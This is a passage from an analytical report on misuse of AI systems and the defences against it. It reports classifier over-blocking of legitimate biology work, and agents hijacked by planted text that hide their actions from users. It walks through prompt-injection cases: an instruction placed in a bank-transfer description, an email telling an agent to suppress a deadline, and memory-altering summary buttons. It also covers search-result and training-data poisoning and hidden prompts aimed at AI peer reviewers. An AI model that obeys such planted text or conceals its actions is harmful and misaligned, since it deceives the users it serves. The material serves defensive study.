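Attribution makes a ban more effective because once investigators know who is behind an account, they can look for that person's other accounts. After banning the Changsha group, for example, Anthropic added monitoring to catch related activity.

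Strengthening is meant to stop the next person who tries the same thing. One example is the classifier that Anthropic built after Amazon's discovery, although that warning came from researchers rather than criminals. The classifier took a little over two weeks, which is fast for a repair, but the ShinyHunters affiliate took over a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Unless the developer notices such an attack while it is happening, a ban protects only later victims.

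Bans are a weak deterrent on their own. If the only penalty is a closed account and a new one costs $200, an attacker who is sure to be caught still loses only $200. A ban may not delay the attacker for long either. The Changsha group saved its target lists, stolen credentials and standing instructions between sessions. If it kept those files on its own machines, it could have resumed work soon after opening another account.

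A ban matters more to users who can't easily come back, such as a registered company that relies on its account or a laboratory with approved access to Mythos. Identity checks therefore make misuse harder and also increase the penalty for it, because the user could lose access that is hard to regain.

Somebody banned by one company can try another, so companies need to share information. NIST would like the sharing to include cloud providers, app stores and sites that host downloadable models, all of which may see signs of misuse that a developer can't. However, sharing also risks spreading mistakes, because a user wrongly banned by one developer could be banned by others that act on the same tip without checking it.

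Companies also need to agree on how serious a newly discovered jailbreak is. Anthropic is drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. In the current proposal, a jailbreak scores higher if it

- takes the user further beyond existing tools
- works for more kinds of attack
- needs less effort to turn into an attack
- is easier to find

Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion because weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. If such a scale had existed in June, the company and the US government might have agreed sooner on how worried to be.

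### Police and courts

A developer can close accounts, but it can't fine or imprison anyone. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) point out that penalties are imposed after the harm but mainly help by deterring people who are still deciding whether to cause it. This works only if those people believe the threat. If one misuser in a thousand faces a $50,000 judgment, the expected penalty is $50, and someone who expects to make thousands will ignore it.

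A company can take harmful users to court without waiting for the police. In December 2024 Microsoft sued a network it calls Storm-2139 in a US federal court. Microsoft said the network used stolen customer credentials to reach its Azure OpenAI service, bypassed the safeguards and resold the access to buyers, some of whom made sexual images of celebrities. The court let Microsoft seize a website important to the operation. In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and said it was preparing to refer cases to law enforcement. It also reported that some members of the network had begun to blame one another.

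Seizing the website raises the cost term in the rule for the whole network, wherever its members live. Naming defendants raises the penalty term, but mainly for people whom a court can reach or who have a job or reputation to protect. A defendant in Iran can probably ignore an American judgment by staying there, and the prospect of a lawsuit will not deter a state intelligence service. Lawsuits are also slow and expensive, so companies will tend to save them for large operations.

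### The burden on honest users

When harmful requests are rare, even an accurate classifier blocks more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a classifier blocks 99% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it correctly blocks 99 and wrongly blocks about 10,000, so only about 1% of the blocked requests are harmful.

When Fable 5 came out, Anthropic's classifier blocked almost all questions about biology, and the company accepted that most of them were innocent. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the classifier became a running joke and that some people's sessions stopped in the middle of a task. Anthropic's own tests had suggested that the model could significantly help someone trying to make biological weapons, and dangerous requests in biology are hard to separate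 from useful ones. Scientists developing a live vaccine, for instance, have to grow the pathogen they want to stop. Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules about what to allow.

The published figures suggest that the burden has fallen since the launch.

| Date (2026) | Version | Reported blocking |
|---|---|---|
| June | Fable 5 at launch | In under 5% of sessions overall, but for almost all biology questions |
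| August | Fable 5 with new biology rules | About 85% fewer biology blocks than before |
| November | Fable 5.2 | About 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 (60% fewer in cybersecurity, 40% fewer in biology) |

These figures count all blocks, right or wrong, so none of them is a false-positive rate, meaning the share of harmless requests that a classifier blocks. But if nearly all sessions are harmless, the June figure implies that at most about 5% of harmless sessions had a wrongful block. That average covers large differences, since a novelist might never have seen a block while a biologist saw them constantly. Fewer blocks could also mean that more harmful requests are getting through. According to Pogorelec, Anthropic says that Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as 5.1's.

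Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* called Fable's cybersecurity and biology filters quite sensitive and potentially frustrating, but noted that users are told explicitly when they trigger one. Users who know they were blocked by mistake can rephrase the question or use another model, whereas they may trust a worse answer if it comes without explanation.

Monitoring reduces users' privacy. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* reports that Fable 5 came with a rule that Anthropic would keep all traffic for 30 days. A rule like this lets investigators connect this week's requests with last week's, which makes patterns easier to detect. It also means that a law firm's confidential documents stay on another company's computers for a month. Forrester warns that safety monitoring and potential government access to data are now closely connected.

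Some people lose access altogether. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the restriction on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. By then, some American organisations had regained access to Mythos, while Anthropic was still negotiating access for its other partners.

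Nationality also mattered in the vetting programmes. Research & Development World reported that Anthropic first opened Mythos 5.1 to life scientists at selected US organisations, by invitation, so a vaccine laboratory in Nairobi would not have qualified however good its record. Organisations have since been able to apply, but individuals may still struggle to produce the right documents. A volunteer who maintains a widely used piece of free software has no employer to vouch for them, and a refugee may have no passport. Identity checks are also better at establishing whether someone has documents than whether they intend harm, and GTG-50020 was collecting other people's documents.

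### Open models and downstream defence

All these burdens might seem pointless if a determined criminal can download an open model, meaning one whose weights are public. Rescorla argues that it isn't practical to prevent misuse by sophisticated users. They can run an open model without its filters, remove its trained refusals with very little loss of ability, or download a copy with the refusals already removed. On this view, society should focus on limiting the damage after somebody has used AI to attempt harm.

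Bernardi and colleagues divide downstream measures into three kinds, using phishing as one example. A company can avoid some attacks by making its employees' contact details harder to find. It can defend itself by training staff to spot fraudulent messages and letting very few of them see sensitive files. It can also reduce the damage from a successful theft, for instance by keeping false documents among the real ones. These measures work whichever model the attacker used, and they don't restrict what people can ask a chatbot, for example about biology. Bernardi and colleagues also expect restrictions on models to get harder to maintain as training gets cheaper. The computing to train GPT-3 cost at least an estimated $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later another company was offering the same performance for a tenth of that.

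Rescorla concedes that attackers who switch to an open model must still provide their own computing power and accept slightly worse results. That can be enough to stop a criminal who expects only a small profit. Suppose a fraud is worth $10,000, and a hosted model gives it a 5% chance of success, with costs of $100 and an expected penalty of $50. The expected profit is $350. With an open model, the chance of success falls to 4%, renting computers raises the cost to $450, and no provider monitors its use, so the expected penalty is zero. The criminal now expects to lose $50. If the fraud were worth $1 million, the criminal would expect a profit with either model and go ahead.

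Delay also gives defenders with privileged access time to find and fix flaws. The best Chinese models, which include the strongest open ones, have historically been about six months to a year behind the leaders, although Rescorla notes that some recent ones are competitive on some tasks. Mozilla has worked with Anthropic throughout 2026 to search Firefox for bugs with successive Claude models. A Mozilla engineer quoted by Pogorelec says each round has left fewer and subtler bugs to find. If Mozilla fixes a flaw before open models are good enough to discover it, anyone who has updated their browser is safe from attacks that exploit it.

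The delay is worth much less if nobody installs the fixes. It also helps less in biology, because society can't reduce its vulnerability to a pathogen as quickly as Mozilla can fix a browser. The loss of capability matters more there. A novice who needs patient guidance from a very good model may not get far with a worse one, and their chance of success might fall by much more than the one percentage point in the fraud example.

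Strict blocking has another drawback, which Rescorla's argument doesn't depend on. Once a criminal has moved to an open model, the developer can no longer ban them, warn their victims or learn from their methods. This is a good reason to concentrate the strictest blocks on things that open models can't do well, and to keep answering and monitoring many of the borderline requests that they can. Amazon's technique probably belonged in the second group. A developer should still refuse some requests, such as those for sexual images of children, no matter what other models can produce. For most other requests, the right boundary will change as open models improve, and a block that is worth its burden on honest users now may not be worth it a year later.

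## Outsiders who plant instructions or content for an AI to read

Outsiders who write web pages, emails or forum posts for an AI system to read don't need an account, so bans, rate limits and identity checks do little to stop them. Some plant instructions, hoping the model will follow them. Others plant content, such as a false news story or a glowing review, hoping the model will repeat it. The two need different remedies, because a model that never followed planted instructions could still repeat false content.

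### From planted text to unwanted action

Training can teach a model to give a web page less authority than its user, but the model learns this as a tendency, which a planted instruction with the right wording may overcome.

*How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes a four-step test attack on the app of Bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers.

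1. The attacker sends the victim €0.02 and writes instructions for the bank's AI assistant in the description of the transfer.
2. The victim opens the app and asks the assistant for recent transactions.
3. The bank's software fetches the records, including the description, and passes them to the model.
4. The model treats the description as an instruction and shows the victim a phishing message.

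The message appears inside the bank's own app, where people have good reason to trust what they read. This was a proof of concept by a company that sells protection against such attacks, and nobody lost money.

In the Bunq test the victim still had to fall for the message, but an agent can do the harm itself. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. One email looks like marketing but contains planted instructions to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The agent follows them, and the user, who sees nothing wrong with the summary, misses the deadline. Most agents record their actions, but the records are so long and complicated that few people could find the problem there.

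Planted text can also last. An assistant may save it in its memory and use it weeks later, or a developer may collect it as training data for a future model.

### Thieves

Thieves want payments, or data they can use or sell. The fake software documentation described earlier, which Infosecurity Magazine covered in July 2026, was an attempt to get cryptocurrency, and GTG-50020 attacked an AI vendor's testing system to get data.

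Researchers have so far demonstrated more of these attacks than thieves have been caught using. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agent security* that four research teams broke AI agents within ten days in July 2026, using routes such as Claude's browser extension and poisoned memory. All four exploited the same underlying flaw. Underhill (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals are now developing tools for prompt injection, so the gap may be closing. An attack takes less effort with a ready-made tool, so thieves who could not have written it themselves may find it worth trying.

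### Companies that want recommendations

Many websites have a "Summarize with AI" button, which opens the reader's assistant with a request already typed in. Microsoft (2026) found companies adding a second request that told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. An assistant that saves this to memory will then treat the company's wish as its user's preference. Somebody who clicked the button to summarise a blog post might get biased advice about a large purchase weeks later, and would have no reason to connect the two.

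Microsoft's researchers looked at AI-related links in 60 days of email traffic and found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and legal services. All were real businesses rather than criminal groups, and one sold security products. The companies needed almost no skill, because free software generates the buttons. Its makers advertise it as an "SEO growth hack for LLMs" (SEO, or search engine optimisation, means arranging a website so that it ranks highly in search results).

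These figures are for attempts, whether or not they succeeded. Microsoft says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported. It also looked only at links in email, so it would have missed any company that kept its buttons only on its own website. The shopping assistant's register still needs updating, because it lists only product pages as the seller's way in, and real sellers have also targeted memory.

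A company can influence an assistant without giving it any instructions. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) studies agents that run many searches and write a report with citations. For many topics, these agents repeatedly retrieve the same few pages that anybody can add to, such as Reddit threads. The researchers altered the search results on their way to the agent, without changing the real web pages. In one test, they added a twelve-word recommendation for a fictional restaurant to a Reddit result, and the agent praised the restaurant in its report on Mexican food in Austin.

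The chance that a report mentions the planted product is the chance that the search returns the altered page, multiplied by the chance that the report then mentions the product. Zhang and colleagues found that when the search returned a single altered page, with as few as 13 added words, 38–51% of reports mentioned the product. If a search returned the page 60% of the time and 45% of those reports mentioned the product, 27% of all reports would mention it. In a separate test with 460 questions about risky supplements, altering one page made the agents recommend an invented compound 10% of the time.

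These tests used open research agents. Running the full attack on commercial ones would have meant planting falsehoods on the live web, but Zhang and colleagues did find that 12.1% of citations in Google's Gemini Deep Research pointed to pages written by users. A less formal experiment suggests that commercial systems have the same weakness. In *Poisoning AI Training Data*, Schneier quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a fake ranking of technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs. Leading chatbots were repeating it within 24 hours. Despite Schneier's title, the chatbots almost certainly found the article through search rather than training, since developers don't retrain their models overnight.

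In June 2026 the moderators of a Reddit forum on biohacking banned new posts about peptides and hormone replacement. They said companies selling these treatments had been secretly spamming the forum to influence chatbots, according to 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*.

### States that want belief

The Pravda network, a collection of pro-Kremlin websites, published 3.6 million articles in 2024. It has few human readers. Some of its sites get about 1,000 visitors a month, according to the German broadcaster DW, while the Russian state channel RT's site gets more than 14.4 million visits. Analysts therefore suspect that its operators publish for search engines and AI models.

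*A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) reported an audit by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. NewsGuard asked ten chatbots about 15 false claims that the Moscow-based network had spread, and the chatbots repeated them 33% of the time. A few months later, NewsGuard's *AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) reported 24%. This isn't clear evidence of improvement, because the second figure covers every failure to counter a claim, including failures to answer.

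*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a study from October 2025, disputes the explanation. Its researchers repeatedly put 13 questions to four chatbots. Of the 416 answers, 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site. All 34 answers that cited Pravda came from narrow questions that closely matched its own stories, and questions about widely debunked falsehoods produced none. If the network had changed the models' general behaviour, its sites should have appeared in answers to both kinds of question. The researchers attribute the citations to data voids, topics that reliable sources barely cover, so that a search finds little except propaganda. They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions and for including in its count some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation.

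The study is small and described as preliminary. Propagandists can also create a data void deliberately by inventing an event, since no reliable newspaper will have covered it. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), by GDI, which studies disinformation, gives the example of a Russian claim to have captured a Ukrainian town called Volnoye. GDI tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on topics that only Kremlin-aligned sites covered. Both repeated the contested claims in about 70% of their answers. Of those answers, Mistral presented the claim as true in 48% and Claude in 28%. When asked about Volnoye, Claude named Russian state media as the source and said it had found no independent confirmation.

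GDI's 70% describes the worst case. In *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, Greene and Shapiro (2026) put 6,000 questions to five leading models, some drawn from Kremlin propaganda and others from ordinary news about Ukraine. Fewer than 10% of nearly 90,000 answers agreed with Kremlin narratives, and the rate was even lower for the ordinary questions. So people who ask a chatbot how the war is going will rarely get propaganda, but the risk is much greater when they ask it to check a rumour they have heard.

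How often an assistant cites sources tied to hostile states also depends on the user's language. In *LLM grooming, measured*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026) collected 18,263 answers about Latvia's 2026 election from four AI assistants. The assistants cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states in 34.6% of their Russian answers, 9.8% of their English ones and 4.0% of their Latvian ones. Such sources appeared most often on well-documented topics, a pattern that data voids can't explain. Pravda accounted for only 1% of these citations, and most of the rest went to openly Russian state media and institutions. The answers were generally factual, so a citation doesn't mean the assistant repeated a lie. A developer who tested only in English, or only for Pravda, would miss most of these citations.

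Propaganda in training data is harder to study and to remove. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) examined Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train on. The archive held 37 English-language Pravda pages in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later, though that is only about 0.002% of the two billion items in a single monthly release. DFRLab couldn't test whether models had learned from these pages, because the model it used, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base, predates most of Pravda's output. But the model could complete an RT article almost word for word from its opening sentence. The article, which made false claims about American laboratories in Ukraine, was in the archive at least 17 times. Being in the archive doesn't guarantee that a model will reproduce a text, however. DFRLab could not get the model to reproduce anything from a site belonging to Doppelgänger,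 another Russian campaign, even though the archive held nearly 10,000 of the site's pages.

Governments may have more influence through the media they control at home. *State media control influences large language models* (2026) reports that models describe China's institutions and leaders more favourably when asked in Chinese than in English. It traces part of this difference to training data and concludes that states now have a stronger incentive to control their media. No safeguard against planted text would detect state media material, because most of it was written for human readers.

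### Protesters who want to spoil the data

Some people plant falsehoods because they object to AI companies collecting their writing, or to AI in general. In June 2026, members of the Reddit group r/poisonai posted that Donald Trump had died of rabies after a bite from his vice president. DuckDuckGo's AI search summary then included the false claim that Trump was dead. Some accounts, such as AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026), treat this as the poisoning of a language model. The OECD's *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026) leaves open whether the false posts entered through training or through the material the system was reading. They much more likely entered through the material it was reading, since the summary repeated the story so soon after the posts appeared.

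Poison Fountain, a project that began in January 2026, tries to get AI companies' web crawlers to collect training data that will damage future models. Nobody has shown that it has damaged one. Futurism relays a claim that the project's members work for major American AI companies. Employees who tamper with their own employer's model have better access than outsiders, and the safeguards against them need to be different.

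The project's supporters can take encouragement from a 2025 study cited by DFRLab, in which Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that 250 malicious documents were enough to compromise models with up to 13 billion parameters (weights). But the documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a particular trigger phrase, a much narrower effect than making a model worse at everything. Planted documents also have to survive the filters developers use to clean their data.

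Making it harder to plant content may not discourage protesters, but some of them want publicity, which helps the developer. For example, anyone can read r/poisonai, so a developer can exclude its posts from what its AI reads.

### Keeping instructions apart from data

The obvious remedy for planted instructions is to make the model follow its user and treat everything else as information. Developers mark which text came from outside, train models to ignore commands in that text, and use classifiers to look for known attacks. Microsoft says Copilot uses this kind of filtering and separation.

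These defences have improved, but attackers who adapt still get past them. Dziemian and colleagues ran a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. An attempt succeeded only if the agent did the harmful thing and, in nearly every scenario, also hid it from the user. The competitors succeeded 8,648 times, at a roughly constant rate throughout. More capable models were not reliably safer. The researchers call their results an upper bound for attacks of this type, because competitors could see the conversation they were attacking and a real attacker usually can't.

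Anthropic publishes unusually detailed figures for its own models. The table includes some of these figures, as reported by VentureBeat and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*.

| Agent and test | Attacker's success rate |
|---|---|
| 13 models in the public competition | From 0.5% of attempts (Claude Opus 4.5) to 8.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its screen, no added safeguards | 17.8% after one attempt, 78.6% after 200 |
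| The same, with safeguards | 57.1% after 200 attempts |
| Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment | 0% after 200 attempts |
| Claude Opus 4.8 on a general test by the security company Gray Swan | 5.5% after 15 attempts |
| Claude Opus 5 on the same test | 2.0% after 15 attempts |
| Claude Opus 5 browsing the web | 0% across 129 scenarios |

If each attempt on Opus 4.6 had independently had a 17.8% chance of success, at least one of 200 attempts would almost certainly have succeeded. The actual success rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%, presumably because nothing the attacker tried worked in some scenarios. A developer therefore learns more from knowing which tasks are vulnerable than from an average across all of them.

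Opus 5's browser result is very good, but it doesn't show that the problem has gone away. Zero successes in 129 scenarios would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%, even if the scenarios were a fair sample of real attacks. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. Comparisons between companies are also unreliable. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes tests of another model by Gray Swan's automated attacker, warns that the attacker trained against Claude models, so it may be better at attacking some models than others.

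Separation has a more basic limit, because some attacks don't rely on instructions in outside content. The "Summarize with AI" buttons put the company's request into the user's own message, where a model is supposed to follow instructions. The planted restaurant review contained only information, which the agent was supposed to use.

### Limiting what an agent can do

Some injections will work, so a developer can also limit what a successful one can do. For example, once an agent has read text from a stranger, the developer can stop it from spending money or sending private data for the rest of that task. The shopping assistant could use one model, with no access to the user's card, to read sellers' pages and fill in a form with the product, price and shop. An ordinary program would then check that the shop is on a list of verified shops before paying. Hidden text could still make the model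 choose a bad kettle, but it couldn't send the money to a thief's account.

Restricting what an assistant can do makes it less useful. One that can't send anything after reading an email can't reply to it. Restrictions also do little against harmful actions that resemble the agent's normal work. Dziemian and colleagues deliberately chose such actions for their competition. A coding agent needs permission to edit code to fix a bug, and the same permission lets it insert a backdoor for an attacker.

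The developer can also require the user's approval before anything irreversible, such as a payment, a deletion or a public post. Ordinary software should write the approval request, using the real amount and recipient, because a hijacked agent may invent a plausible explanation for its action. The requests also have to be rare, because someone who approves forty harmless actions a day will probably approve the next one without reading it.

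It can be hard to say in advance which actions are irreversible. Marking an email as read takes one click to undo, but if it causes the user to miss a deadline, the consequences may be permanent. Asking the user for approval also doesn't help much against biased recommendations, because the user will approve the purchase of a bad kettle if the assistant has just called it the best one available.

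### Choosing sources and setting rules

The bluntest defence against planted content is to exclude some sources. When Zhang and colleagues removed all user-written pages from the search results, their attack stopped working, but the reports got worse, because forums often have the most useful advice. Simple filters for suspicious text did not reliably find the planted passages.

Excluding known propaganda sites reduces answer quality less but may also achieve less. GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to avoid. Without the list, those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers. With the list, they appeared for only one. The number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly differed (10 in one condition and 13 in the other), though the sample is too small to rule out a modest benefit. The list may have made little difference because other sites had copied the claims.

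Being open about weak evidence is probably better. In its answer about Volnoye, Claude told the reader who had made the claim and that no independent source had confirmed it. A shopping assistant could likewise say that its only evidence for a supplement is one anonymous comment. This works even against sources that nobody has put on a list, though it depends on people reading the caveat.

Platforms can remove planted material at its source, but they did not write their rules with AI readers in mind. Reddit told AdNews that it had not acted against r/poisonai because the group is "clearly satire". That is reasonable if the readers are people, who can tell that the claim about the vice president biting someone is false. The ban on peptide posts, by contrast, is too broad, because it also stops honest users from discussing their treatment.

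Government restrictions can also fail to stop AI systems from passing on blocked content. The European Union blocked RT and Sputnik in 2022. In September 2026, Reporters Without Borders found that most chatbots still gave users access to content from sanctioned Russian outlets (reported in The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda*, 2026).

### Marketing or manipulation

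Companies that want recommendations are the hardest of these actors to plan for, because much of what they do is ordinary marketing. Search engine optimisation is an industry worth more than $80 billion a year. A newer practice, generative engine optimisation, aims to get a company's pages into AI answers. Zhang and colleagues cite research showing that authoritative language, quotations and statistics can affect whether a model uses a page. Adding these to a page about one's own product is generally legal and may even improve the page. Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, told AdNews that "it might be poisoning, or it might be a brand campaign", depending on one's perspective.

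Microsoft compares the memory buttons to adware, software that shows people advertisements without their informed consent. This suggests asking, as a practical test, whether the technique would still work if the buyer could see it and knew who was behind it.

| What the seller does | What the buyer can see | A sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes accurate specifications that AI systems can read easily | Everything | Use them |
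| Adds statistics and expert quotations to attract citations | The claims and who is making them | Use them, but check them against independent sources |
| Praises its product on a forum while posing as a customer | The praise, but not who wrote it | Give anonymous praise little weight |
| Offers a summary button that also changes the assistant's memory | Very little, unless they inspect the link | Ask the user before saving anything |
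| Hides text telling assistants to rank its product first | Nothing | Ignore the text and consider penalising the seller |

The test lets a developer act against concealment without having to decide how much persuasion is too much. It doesn't settle every case, because a page can be entirely open and still mislead people by leaving things out, as advertising often does.

Even when a technique clearly fails the test, the usual deterrents are weak. The developer has no account to ban, and the police are unlikely to investigate a summary button. The seller's costs are low. Suppose Colin, the charger seller from the earlier persona, expects hidden text to bring in an extra $120 of profit a month. Paying a freelancer $80 leaves him with $40, and using a free plugin leaves him with all $120. If his competitors are already doing it, he may feel he has to do the same.

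The developer can still threaten to drop Colin from the shopping assistant's results. If losing that channel would cost him $4,000, even a 5% chance of getting caught each month has an expected monthly cost of $200, and the free plugin is no longer worth using. But the developer needs to be sure that Colin planted the instructions. If it penalised sellers for any hidden instructions on their pages, a rival could post some in a customer review on Colin's page and get him removed. The penalty should therefore apply only to text that the seller controls, and Colin should have a way to appeal.

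## People and firms that game an AI's decisions about them

Colin wanted an AI system to prefer his product. Many other people want to influence a system because it is making a decision about them. A borrower wants a loan, a job applicant wants an interview, a hospital wants an insurer to pay its bill, and an author wants a journal to accept a paper. They already supply the information the system uses, so they can try to influence it without breaking in or planting anything on a web page. Most of them aren't criminals, and much of what they do is legal.

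*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that uses a model to choose its students. Children from homes with many books tend to do well, so the model counts the parents' books. Parents who find this out can fill an attic with books that nobody reads. The paper calls this gaming, which means getting an unintended advantage by methods that are neither dishonest nor against the rules. Some applicants also lie, and a developer has to plan for both.

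### When a better score is worth the cost

Hardt and colleagues describe gaming as a contest between two players, Jury and Contestant, in a model called strategic classification. Jury publishes a rule that accepts or rejects people according to their features, *x*. Contestant sees the rule and can change *x* to *x′* at a cost of *c*(*x*, *x′*), but will do so only if the gain from a better decision exceeds the cost. Jury wants to make the decisions that would be right for people's original features. Because it moves first, it should choose the rule that works best once everyone has responded.

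Suppose a loan is worth $500 to each applicant, the lender approves anyone who scores at least 600, and each extra point costs $10. An applicant will pay for up to 50 points, so anyone with a real score above 550 can pass. If the lender wants only people with real scores of 600 or more, it will wrongly approve everyone between 550 and 600.

The lender can raise the pass mark to 650. For people with real scores below 600, reaching it would cost more than the loan is worth to them, so the lender's decisions are accurate again. But an honest applicant with a real score of 620, who used to pass without spending anything, now has to spend $300 on points. If real scores between 600 and 650 are evenly spread, people in that range spend an average of $250 each, which is half of what the loan is worth to them. The lender pays none of this. As Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) observe in *Manipulation-Proof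 Machine Learning*, a firm may be satisfied with a rule that makes everybody spend effort on gaming, even if society would be better off without it.

The higher mark is accurate only because everyone pays the same price for a point. Suppose half the applicants pay $10 and the other half, who are less familiar with the system, pay $20. Then no single mark is right for both groups. At 650, the second group can afford only 25 points, so those with real scores between 600 and 625 fail even though they deserve the loan. Lowering the mark to 625 lets them in, but also admits people from the first group with real scores between 575 and 600.

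Finding the best rule is also computationally hard. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for costs like the price of books, where the cost of moving between two states depends on a separate value for each state. For general costs, they prove that even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P equals NP. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) adds that even finding a rule that no small change would improve can be hard. In practice, developers have to simplify the costs and accept a rule that is good enough.

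### A field experiment in Kenya

To use any of this, a lender needs to know how hard gaming is for real people. In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) measured this in Nairobi, where many people borrow through apps that assess them by how they use their phones. The researchers recruited 1,557 smartphone owners and gave them an app that recorded more than 1,000 features of their behaviour, such as how many calls they made. Financial regulations ruled out real loans, so the app paid people according to its predictions about them, such as their income or intelligence.

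In some weeks the payment didn't depend on behaviour, which showed how people normally used their phones. In other weeks the app rewarded one randomly chosen behaviour, for example by paying 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. This showed how easily people could change each behaviour. Changing the number of texts sent was about 14 times easier than changing the number of outgoing calls.

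The researchers assumed that each further change in a behaviour costs a person more than the last. A typical person then changes a behaviour by the reward per unit divided by a cost figure for that behaviour. The standard rule for predicting income subtracted about 0.4 cents for each text sent and added about 0.6 cents for each outgoing call. Given the estimated costs, a typical person would respond by sending about 11 fewer texts a week but making only one more call. The manipulation-resistant rule therefore cut the deduction for texts to about 0.1 cents and kept most of the reward for calls.

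In the last stage, the app offered people up to 1,000 shillings if it guessed, for example, that they were high earners. The researchers randomly assigned people to a standard or a resistant rule, and either kept the rule secret or disclosed it. One disclosed rule, shown in an online appendix by Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026), started at 200 shillings, took off one for every ten texts sent and added five for every ten calls made. People could also move sliders to see what different behaviour would earn them.

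The table shows the typical error in the payments, in dollars, across all the characteristics that the app predicted.

| Rule | Kept secret | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Manipulation-resistant | $3.71 | $4.13 |

When people knew the rule, the resistant version's errors were 11% smaller than the standard version's, a statistically significant difference (*p* = 0.021). For income alone, the difference was not statistically significant. Disclosing the standard rule raised its error by 23%, while switching from a secret standard rule to a disclosed resistant one would have raised error by only 9.3%.

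This is good evidence that a developer can make a rule more reliable by planning for gaming, but weaker evidence of how much a lender would save. Phone use explained only about 3% of the differences in people's incomes, and the errors were about as large as the average payment. A real credit model should predict better, and a borrower who needs a large loan may try much harder to game it.

The experiment also supports the worry that some people can game a decision more easily than others. People at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as people at the 10th percentile, the same ratio as between the two groups of loan applicants. Self-reported technical skill explained only a little of this difference, so a lender couldn't correct for it just by asking people how good they are with phones.

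### Hidden instructions to AI reviewers

Authors can game a review more directly if the reviewer gives their paper to an AI model. In July 2025, the newspaper Nikkei Asia reported that researchers had hidden instructions to such models in manuscripts on the preprint server arXiv. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) examines 18 of these manuscripts. Some instructions asked for a positive review, while others set out a detailed evaluation framework. One defence was that the instructions were traps for reviewers who used AI against the rules. The study rejects this defence because the instructions consistently favoured the authors. A trap could have told the model to include an unusual word, without asking for praise.

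Eighteen may be a small part of the total, since authors can add an instruction for the review and delete it before publication. *‘Give this paper a good review’* (Retraction Watch, 2026) describes a case that fits this pattern. Nick Brown, who looks for misconduct in research, searched a preprint for the word "Ignore" and found an instruction to give a "balanced but ultimately good review". It was in tiny text in a figure, in the same colour as the graph, and was missing from the journal version. *Retracted paper exposes how hidden prompts can sway AI peer review* (Tomorrow's Publisher, 2026) reports that the publisher, Taylor & Francis, retracted the paper after its authors confirmed that they had inserted the instruction. Retraction is a serious penalty for a researcher, but in this case it depended on one person running a search.

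Other people awaiting decisions have tried the same thing. Techdirt reported in August 2026 that a plaintiff without a lawyer hid instructions in court filings, then hid more after getting caught.

Journals and conferences disagree about whether reviewers should use AI. In 2025, Elsevier banned it, while Springer Nature allowed limited use if reviewers disclosed it. Conferences have a strong reason to want the help. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) notes that the AI conference AAAI received nearly 29,000 papers for 2026, about twice as many as the year before, and that overworked junior researchers do much of the reviewing without pay. AI reviews are also improving. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) found AI reviews better than those of well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct.

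Some conferences have therefore openly brought AI into the process. King and Worthington report that AAAI added one labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers. An author who manipulates that review changes only one opinion, and the people making the decision know it came from an AI. CHI, a conference on human–computer interaction, is testing several AI tools for its 2027 edition. Cox, Tang and colleagues (2026) stress in *AI-Assisted Tools in the CHI 2027 Papers Review Process* that humans remain responsible.

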